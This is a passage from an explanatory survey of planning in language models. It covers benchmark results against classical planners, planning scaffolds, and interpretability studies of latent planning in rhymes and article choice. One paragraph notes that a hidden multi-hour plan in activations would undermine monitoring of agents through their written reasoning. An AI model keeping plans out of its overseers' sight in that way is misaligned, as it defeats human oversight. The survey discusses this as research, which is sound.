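Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback on 50 problems of each type that it had previously failed. It solved 82 percent of the Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of the Logistics problems, but only 10 percent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, feedback would raise GPT-4's overall Blocksworld success rate from 34 percent to about 88 percent (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82).

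GPT-4's faulty plans were also useful as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. When the problems used misleading names, starting from GPT-4's plans saved no steps.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The table compares the number of problems it solved, out of 600, with earlier results for GPT-4 and the results for Fast Downward, a classical planner.

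| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The improvement didn't extend to longer problems. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24 percent. When given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote full but unworkable plans for 54.

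Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but o1 seemed to them to be an approximate reasoner. Their remaining objections were mostly about speed, cost and reliability. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second on a personal computer and guaranteed a correct answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) combined o1 models with outside checkers, which restored the guarantee and improved the results further.

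Other researchers also found that models had improved at planning but had not mastered it. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), Sel, Jia and Jin reported that a better prompting method let models beat the human baseline without outside feedback. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Goebel and Zips tested nine models on five PDDL domains. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4 percent of the problems.

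### A test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control, planetary rovers and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, which reduced the risk that a model had already seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. PlanBench's usual Blocksworld set stops at 5 blocks and 16 steps.

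Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task, and VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners ran on the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline. Corrêa and Seipp helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favor the language models.

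The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
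| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could be chance. The gaps between their scores in the eight domains add up to 79 tasks, so they had different outcomes on at least that many. If 79 coin flips decided which model succeeded on each of those tasks, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of √79 ≈ 8.9.

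Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu also comes from two domains with repetitive plans. In one, the planner makes sandwiches for children with allergies, and in the other it collects spanners to tighten nuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of these 90 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu was ahead by 181 to 156, with its largest lead on the rover tasks (31 to 16). The best model and the best general-purpose planners are therefore roughly level overall, but they do well in different domains.

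The results with random names are the strongest evidence against the claim that models only retrieve familiar plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming, although GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's reasoning text showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. Memory of similar problems may therefore have helped. But Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains, so recognition alone can't explain the result.

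Renaming can still make other models much worse at planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates in Blocksworld problems, and the rate of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The model still attempted every problem, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

The models need far more computation than the planners. Each planner ran on one processor core and typically solved its tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time. The models also can't guarantee that their plans are valid, so a user still needs a program like VAL to discard the invalid ones.

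Another limit is that any valid plan counted as a success, however long it was. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest total action cost, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

### What a planning scaffold still adds

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a scaffold. In the scaffold, the model translates a plain-English problem into PDDL and repairs the translation over up to four rounds. A classical planner such as Fast Downward then finds the plan.

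On four sets of PlanBench problems, the scaffold raised GPT-5 mini's average success rate from 76.6 to 91.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7 to 89.7 percent. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent with or without it, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points.

Newer models can still need the scaffold. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28 percent alone, well below GPT-5 mini, and 97.5 percent with the scaffold. It may have scored low alone because it wrote much less reasoning in this test, but that is a guess. The scoring is also imprecise, because GPT-5 mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same results three times, the success rate sometimes varied by 10 points or more.

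The scaffold can also make a model perform worse. On hard Sokoban problems, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78 to 20 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76 to 68 percent, though it helped GPT-5 mini.

Where the scaffold helped, much of the gain probably came from the classical planner. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold without such a planner. Small open models ran in OpenCode and kept four files: states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with an ordinary chain of thought. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change, but did little for questions about whether a state could ever be reached, which require looking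 many steps ahead. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest closed models may behave differently.

### Can models find the shortest plan?

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the shortest plan exactly. In most of them, each block needed for the goal started in its own tower. If *d* is the number of blocks on top of a goal block and *m* is the number of goal blocks, the shortest plan has

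2 × (sum of all *d*) + 2(*m* − 1)

actions. In their smallest problem with increasing difficulty on every dimension, one goal block had seven blocks on top of it and the other had three. Clearing them takes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 actions, and stacking one on the other takes 2 more, so the shortest plan has 22.

Gemini solved 16 of the 33 problems in this series, and every valid plan was as short as possible, including one with 536 steps. On harder problems it found no valid plan. LAMA solved the seven easiest, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none. However, both planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test.

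The problems also have a simple structure, since clearing one tower doesn't affect the others. A short program written for this type of problem could solve all of them. In a variant where each tower held two goal blocks and the plan had to alternate between towers, Gemini solved 18 of 50 problems but found the shortest plan for only five. With eight towers, for example, its plan took 110 steps, while LAMA found the shortest plan, which took 84. Gemini seems to have a very good strategy for independent towers and a less efficient one for towers that interact.

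A newer model has helped with optimal planning by writing part of a planner. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics, which are formulas that estimate the remaining cost from a given state. A* search uses these estimates to decide which state to explore next, and it finds an optimal plan if the estimate *h*(*s*) is never higher than the true remaining cost *h*\*(*s*):

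*h*(*s*) ≤ *h*\*(*s*) for every reachable state *s*

In the elevator domain, the model's formula is 2*W* + *R* + *F*, where *W* is the number of passengers still waiting, *R* is the number already aboard, and *F* is the number of other floors the elevator must still visit. Each waiting passenger counts twice because they have to get on and off, while those aboard only have to get off. With two people waiting, one aboard and four other floors to visit, at least 2 × 2 + 1 + 4 = 9 actions remain.

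GPT-5.6 Sol also proved that each heuristic never overestimates, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. With these heuristics, the search solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The model worked in an agent loop, using test results to revise its code and proofs. Once the model had finished a heuristic, the planner could solve new tasks in that domain without calling it again. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended a similar division of labor, but they expected the model to suggest plans, whereas here it wrote part of the search program.

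### Planning in one call still involves written steps

Corrêa and colleagues' models had no scaffold, but most of them wrote a long chain of thought before the plan. A model generates each token *y*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt *x* and all the tokens so far:

*P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the model writes that A is now on the table, every later token can depend on that sentence. The chain of thought can therefore serve as a record of the state, much as a file does in an agent loop.

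A model planning without a scaffold can write a very large amount of text. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more for tasks with random names than for ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a 500-step plan would take roughly 23,500 tokens. Failures were more common at high token counts, which suggests that the model was running out of tokens.

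Written reasoning can also help models that aren't trained to produce it at length. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), asking for a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate on 40 tasks from 57.5 to 77.5 percent. Tree of Thoughts lowered the success rate of three of the four models tested, so more elaborate written search isn't always better.

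It is less certain that the written steps describe how the model finds its plan. Bohnet and colleagues read summaries of Gemini's reasoning in which it listed the blocks above each goal block and then removed them in order. They take this and the steady number of tokens per step as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, argues that little concrete evidence supports reading such text as thinking. The text could help the model without accurately describing its computation, and settling this would require evidence from the network's activations.

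Even a perfect chain of thought can use only the information in the prompt and what the model learned in training. That is enough for Blocksworld, where the prompt gives every fact the model needs, but not for a task like fixing a failing test, which depends on results from outside the model.

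## What planning takes place inside the network before it writes?

Researchers look for latent planning in the network's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer. Parts of the network called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model plans a word in advance, its activations must contain the plan before the word appears.

The experiments use small tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an" or finishing a rhyme. In these tasks, researchers can tell which word the model would have to plan and roughly where it will appear.

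### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict something from the network's activations. If a probe can predict the last word of a line before the line begins, the activations already contain information about that word, but the network may not be using it. For example, when a model counts up by twos from 0, a probe at "4" could correctly predict that "10" will come three numbers later, although the model only needs to add two each time.

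An intervention tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change some of these activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes. They can set activations to zero (ablation), push them in a chosen direction (steering) or overwrite them with activations from another prompt (patching).

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied both methods to the same task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. With Llama-3 8B, a small open model, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in almost every layer. By the standard of some earlier studies, this would count as evidence of planning.

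The intervention paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's activations, in every layer, from one prompt to the other. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. That switch happened in fewer than 10 percent of cases for every model tested, and usually the animal didn't change.

The models could still draw on the rest of the prompt, so the choice of animal may have depended on activations at other tokens. But the information the probe found mostly did not determine that choice. The models' sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

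### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count something as latent planning only if the network has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later, and not just as the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

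The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. At "Texas", the network may already have a representation of Austin, and removing it may prevent the model from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning, but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

Backward planning is closer to the ordinary meaning of "planning", since the model's goal influences the earlier steps it takes. But neither condition requires the network to compare several possible plans, as a search algorithm does.

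### How a model gets to "an accountant"

Writing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" requires a little planning. The model has to write "an" before "accountant", but "an" is correct only because "accountant" starts with a vowel.

To see how a model does this, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A single number in the network usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates one part of a layer using a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. If **h** is the input to that part of the layer, the transcoder computes

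**z** = *f*(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁)

output = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂

where training sets the weights *W* and **b**, and *f* is a simple function that helps to keep most of **z** at zero. Each entry in **z** is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the process runs roughly as follows:

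1. The description activates features related to accounting and the word "accountant" while the network is processing "is".
2. Those features activate others that make "an" more likely.
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five models were right more than 80 percent of the time when the answer needed "a". When it needed "an", only the largest model did that well, and the two smallest always chose "a".

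When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on descriptions that needed "a", probably because "a" is more common and a model can choose it without planning.

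Hanna and Ameisen's results count against two explanations that are simpler than planning. The first is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the words often occur together. But when they froze all the other features, the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through the features for "an". The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. But Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit. On those sentences, the smaller models worked out the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed at planning rather than arithmetic.

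The result didn't extend to every similar task. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

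Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The intervention changed the last word and the words leading up to it, so this couplet meets both conditions.

They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

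*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce the Claude result because the model is closed. Several groups have since run similar tests on open models, with mixed results.

### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found only weak planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it seemed to write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused the network to copy information about sound from the end of the first line.

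To test for planning, researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

In the test for backward planning, the steered model filled in the missing last words of second lines that had been written with and without steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both kinds of line, so the words written under steering did no more to prepare for the new rhyme than the original words did.

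The larger models did show some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this in ordinary stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with another:

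steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

Adding this vector at a single token was usually enough to change the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

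They also tested for backward planning. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, that word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. Since the model could no longer see the first line, the rest of the second line must have made a rhyming word more likely. Lines written with steering favored the new rhyme to a similar degree.

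Steering also worked on questions. When a question could lead to the answer "an eye", steering toward "heart" made models write "an" less often and "a" more often. This happened in all 23 models, including some much smaller than the Qwen-3 model that reliably chose "an". The two results are compatible because shifting how often a model writes each article is easier than getting it to choose the right one consistently.

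### Where is the rhyme stored?

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain why these studies disagree. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes detected information about the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, and this signal generally grew with model size.

They then used patching to test whether the models relied on that information. In one example, they took a first line ending in "fright" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". When the patch worked, the second line rhymed with "fear" instead, as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one token.

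| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

In the ten models not shown, patching the newline worked at most 7 percent of the time. The test used only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Gemma-3 27B clearly differs from the other models. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copy most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline, and the model relies on that copy from then on. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B also have rhyme information at the newline but barely use it, much like the animal information in the story experiment.

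Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the other models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues count this last-word effect as planning, but Ma and Rui don't.

Ma and Rui's stricter standard seems better here, because changing the activations at the last word of the first line is almost the same as changing the word itself. Any model that can rhyme should respond to that change, even if it only uses that word when it reaches the end of the second line.

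The test with the missing last word is stronger evidence for Maar and colleagues' position because the model no longer has access to a first line. It is also more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's test, which still steered the model toward the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. Strong steering could have produced the rhyme after either version of the line, hiding any small contribution from the other words.

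The most likely explanation is that many models' lines are slightly biased toward the rhyme, while few models choose the final word before starting the line. Some of this bias could also come from the subject. "Rain" and "vain" rhyme with "pain", so steering toward that sound might bring in weather or disappointment without selecting a particular last word.

Gemma2 9B uses the newline but the larger Llama-3.1 70B doesn't, so size doesn't explain which models use it. The cause may be architecture or training, but Ma and Rui leave this open.

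### Planning and improvising in the same model

A model can also plan on one task and not on another. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports tests of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The researchers counted a case as planning only if suppressing the features for a later token changed the next token, changed at least one other token before the later one, and removed the later token from the output. If the features mattered only just before the model wrote the later token, they called it improvisation.

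Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met the rule. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to". A good rhyme alone is therefore not evidence of planning.

The researchers also examined 60 short Python problems that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. In some unclear cases, the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. In others, suppressing the features turned the output into nonsense, which could happen whether or not the model had a plan.

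One of the 13 problems was to sort pairs by their second element. The model's solution included this code:

```
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second element. Features for "1" were already active at `sorted`. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket right after `marks` and left out the sorting rule. The comma after `marks` therefore depended on a "1" that came eight tokens later.

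This version of Gemma-2-2B had been trained to follow instructions. The base model, without that training, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of them all being on planned problems. The planned problems may just have been harder, though.

The base model sometimes planned, but badly. On a problem that needed a formula for tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction training improves a model's choice of plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. Maar and colleagues similarly found stronger signs of planning in models with instruction training.

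### How far ahead do models plan?

Models seem to plan very little in ordinary text. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later words in a general collection of text, but at eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer plans in models that were writing a chain of thought. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Across 12 sets of problems, they tested whether probes could predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

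In one task, the models counted through a sequence in writing to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 51 percent, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 94 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97 percent for the smaller model.

On questions of general knowledge and common sense, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore describe them as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan. They conclude that models plan only a short way ahead.

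The counting result is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem, because lacking the answer doesn't imply lacking a plan for reaching it. A person counting the same digits wouldn't know the answer until the end either, but would still plan to count them all.

The other probes partly address this problem. With the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy stayed higher for longer on tasks with a regular procedure, such as counting. The probes generally predicted reasoning length badly, except on tasks where it depended on input length.

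Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the distance depends on the task. They trained small models from scratch, some on sentences from an artificial grammar and others on finding paths through a network of numbered points. In a simplified path problem, the prompt might list these connections:

1–11, 11–8, 8–2, 1–17, 17–13, 13–2, 1–23, 23–7

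The model has to find a path from 1 to 2. The paths 1, 11, 8, 2 and 1, 17, 13, 2 are both correct, but moving first to 23 leads to a dead end. The three possible first steps look equally good unless the model works out where they lead.

The researchers compressed the activations for the whole prompt into a code *A*, and the activations behind a later token into a code *B*. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes:

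*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

Mutual information measures how much one code reveals about the other. If each code has two equally likely values and the codes always match, it is 1 bit. If the codes are independent, it is 0.

In the artificial grammar, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. In path-finding, it stayed high, and on shorter paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may be working backward from the goal, as a person might.

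The activations also contained information about the correct path the model didn't take. On short paths, the activations of a model with standard training had 7.6 times as much mutual information with that path as with a wrong one. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the model's accuracy fell from 92 to 60 percent. This suggests the network represents more than one route, although the evidence is weaker on harder problems.

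Mutual information between a model's early activations and its later text can't show that the model uses those activations as a plan. The prompt affects both, so they can be related even if the model works out each step only when it gets there. The tasks also differ in how much the prompt limits the output. A list of connections leaves only two correct paths, while the start of a sentence allows many endings. Some of the difference between the tasks would therefore appear even without planning.

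These limits make the two studies easier to reconcile. Xu and colleagues' models could write down intermediate steps, so they had little need to work out the whole solution first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models had to write the path immediately and could easily go wrong at the first step. Both studies found signs of longer planning on tasks with more structure. The choice between "a" and "an" fits this pattern, because the model can't choose reliably without looking ahead.

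### From a line of verse to hours of work

These plans cover far less than a coding agent has to do. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the newline, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' longer paths had four intermediate points. In Fan and colleagues' coding experiment, the strong models typically took between 50 and 110 turns per task, and each turn could include many lines of reasoning and code.

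None of the studies found a plan for hours of work in a model's activations. That doesn't rule one out, because the methods work best when researchers can name the planned word in advance, and a plan to rewrite one part of a program and then update its tests doesn't correspond to any single word. A hidden plan for hours of work would be a serious problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions, such as refusing a request, but say that little research has done this.

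An agent loop also makes long latent plans harder to maintain. Because activations don't carry over between calls, a plan that isn't written down could easily change from one turn to the next. Thangarajah and colleagues' fine-tuned models worked better even without a separate planning step, but the experiment didn't examine their activations. The models may have learned to plan internally, or just to take better individual steps.

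Larger models and different training could still lead to longer latent plans. During ordinary training, a model predicts each word from the correct earlier words. If it would have chosen "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may create more pressure to plan. Xu and colleagues' smaller model was trained this way and still showed little foresight, but it could write out its reasoning. These studies didn't test the much stronger models that coding agents use now.

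## Is planning by a loop real planning?

Researchers have found only short plans in models' activations, so the plan an agent follows over hours of work is most likely in text, either in chains of thought or in the records that a loop feeds back to the model. People disagree about whether a system that writes and rereads such text is planning or only producing something that looks like a plan.

### Two positions

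On one view, the written plan is an imitation. Each call continues the prompt with text that resembles the many human-written plans in the training data, so a model can write "run the tests, find the fault, fix it" without having worked out what any of these steps will do. Kambhampati and colleagues held this view of earlier models, and *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans may be plausible justifications that don't determine the outcome.

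*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that, to predict the next word, models sometimes infer rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. A model could then represent a planner's intentions much as a novelist represents a character's, without having any of its own.

The opposing view is that the planner is the whole system of model, loop and record. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the cerebral cortex. They argue that stored sentences serve as an agent's beliefs, desires and plans because the program determines how the model uses them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent writes a plan for the next day from its memories and changes it as events occur. A person who plans a trip with a notebook works in a similar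 way, and we still say the person is planning even though the notebook can't think.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need only claim that these agents behave as though they had beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers whether they really have them. On one theory, interpretationism, having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways that can be seen as rational in light of them. By that standard, a Smallville agent with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party is a good candidate for having both.

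Both positions have a weak point. "It only continues text" describes how a model works, but not what it achieves. A classical planner only rewrites lists of facts, and it still finds plans. The notebook comparison is weak because a person remembers a lot between glances at the page. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the paper pointed out that human planners also use beliefs and desires they have never written down, while a language agent would have only the written ones. The model's weights contain general knowledge, but nothing about the current run.

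### Five checks

Two people could agree on everything a coding agent does and still disagree about whether to call it planning. It is more useful to check for the abilities that make planning valuable:

1. Does the system represent the goal?
2. Does it compare alternatives?
3. Does it predict their consequences?
4. Does the plan determine what the system does?
5. Does the system revise the plan when the facts change?

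| Check | BabyAGI | Coding agent with a to-do list | Reasoning model in one call | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the goal | Yes, but has no test for it | Yes, often with tests | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Compares alternatives | Only the order of tasks | Sometimes | Often | Yes, by searching |
| Predicts consequences | No | Partly | Yes, with errors | Yes, under the given rules |
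| Plan determines actions | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if a program executes it |
| Revises the plan | Partly | Usually | Only its own mistakes | Only when someone reruns it |

The classical planner sets the standard for the first three checks. Its goal is a list of facts, its search compares sequences of actions, and the rules give the exact result of each action. A program can execute the plan without deviating from it. But the planner doesn't detect changes in the world, so someone has to run it again when they happen. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a similar rerun for users who ask why a plan doesn't include some other action. The system keeps the steps before the point where the user's action would go, inserts that action, and computes new steps to the goal.

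BabyAGI has an objective but no test for whether the work meets it. It ranks tasks but doesn't compare complete plans, and it never prompts the model to predict what a task will achieve. The queue does determine which task comes next, although the model can invent the task's result. The model can use the latest result when it creates new tasks but not when it reorders the queue.

**A coding agent** has the user's request and often a test suite. Its to-do list holds only one plan, so any comparison happens in the model's reasoning. The agent can make an edit, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail, so it doesn't have to predict everything. The model can rewrite the list after any result, although some of Anthropic's models kept to lists they should have changed. The fourth check is whether the plan controls the system, and a coding agent's list is only a reminder. BabyAGI does better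 on this check, although a plan that controls a system can still be a bad one.

**A reasoning model** can write down several options and the state each would lead to, as the strongest models do on Blocksworld. It makes mistakes but can correct some before answering. It receives no new facts during a call, so it can't respond to changes in the world until a loop calls it again.

A scaffold can also add prediction and comparison as separate steps. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a program simulates each candidate action and discards any whose predicted outcome breaks a safety rule. It then picks the action with the best predicted result, or defers if none is left.

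By these checks, a coding agent built on a good reasoning model does most of what planning involves, while BabyAGI does much less. The two "partly" marks for whether the plan determines the actions are the most uncertain entries, and they matter most to anyone who relies on reading the plan.

### Changing the plan to see what happens

The direct test is to alter or delete the written plan while keeping everything else the same. *Project Ariadne* (2026) expresses this as replacing one reasoning step *s*ₖ with a contradictory step *s*′ₖ and running the agent again from that point:

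*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, …, *s*\*ₙ)

Here *q* is the question and *f* is the agent, which writes all the steps after *s*′ₖ from scratch. If the answer *a*\* stays the same whatever the replacement, the agent probably didn't depend on the original step.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a test of this kind on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, about 2 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 23 percent when it did not reason.

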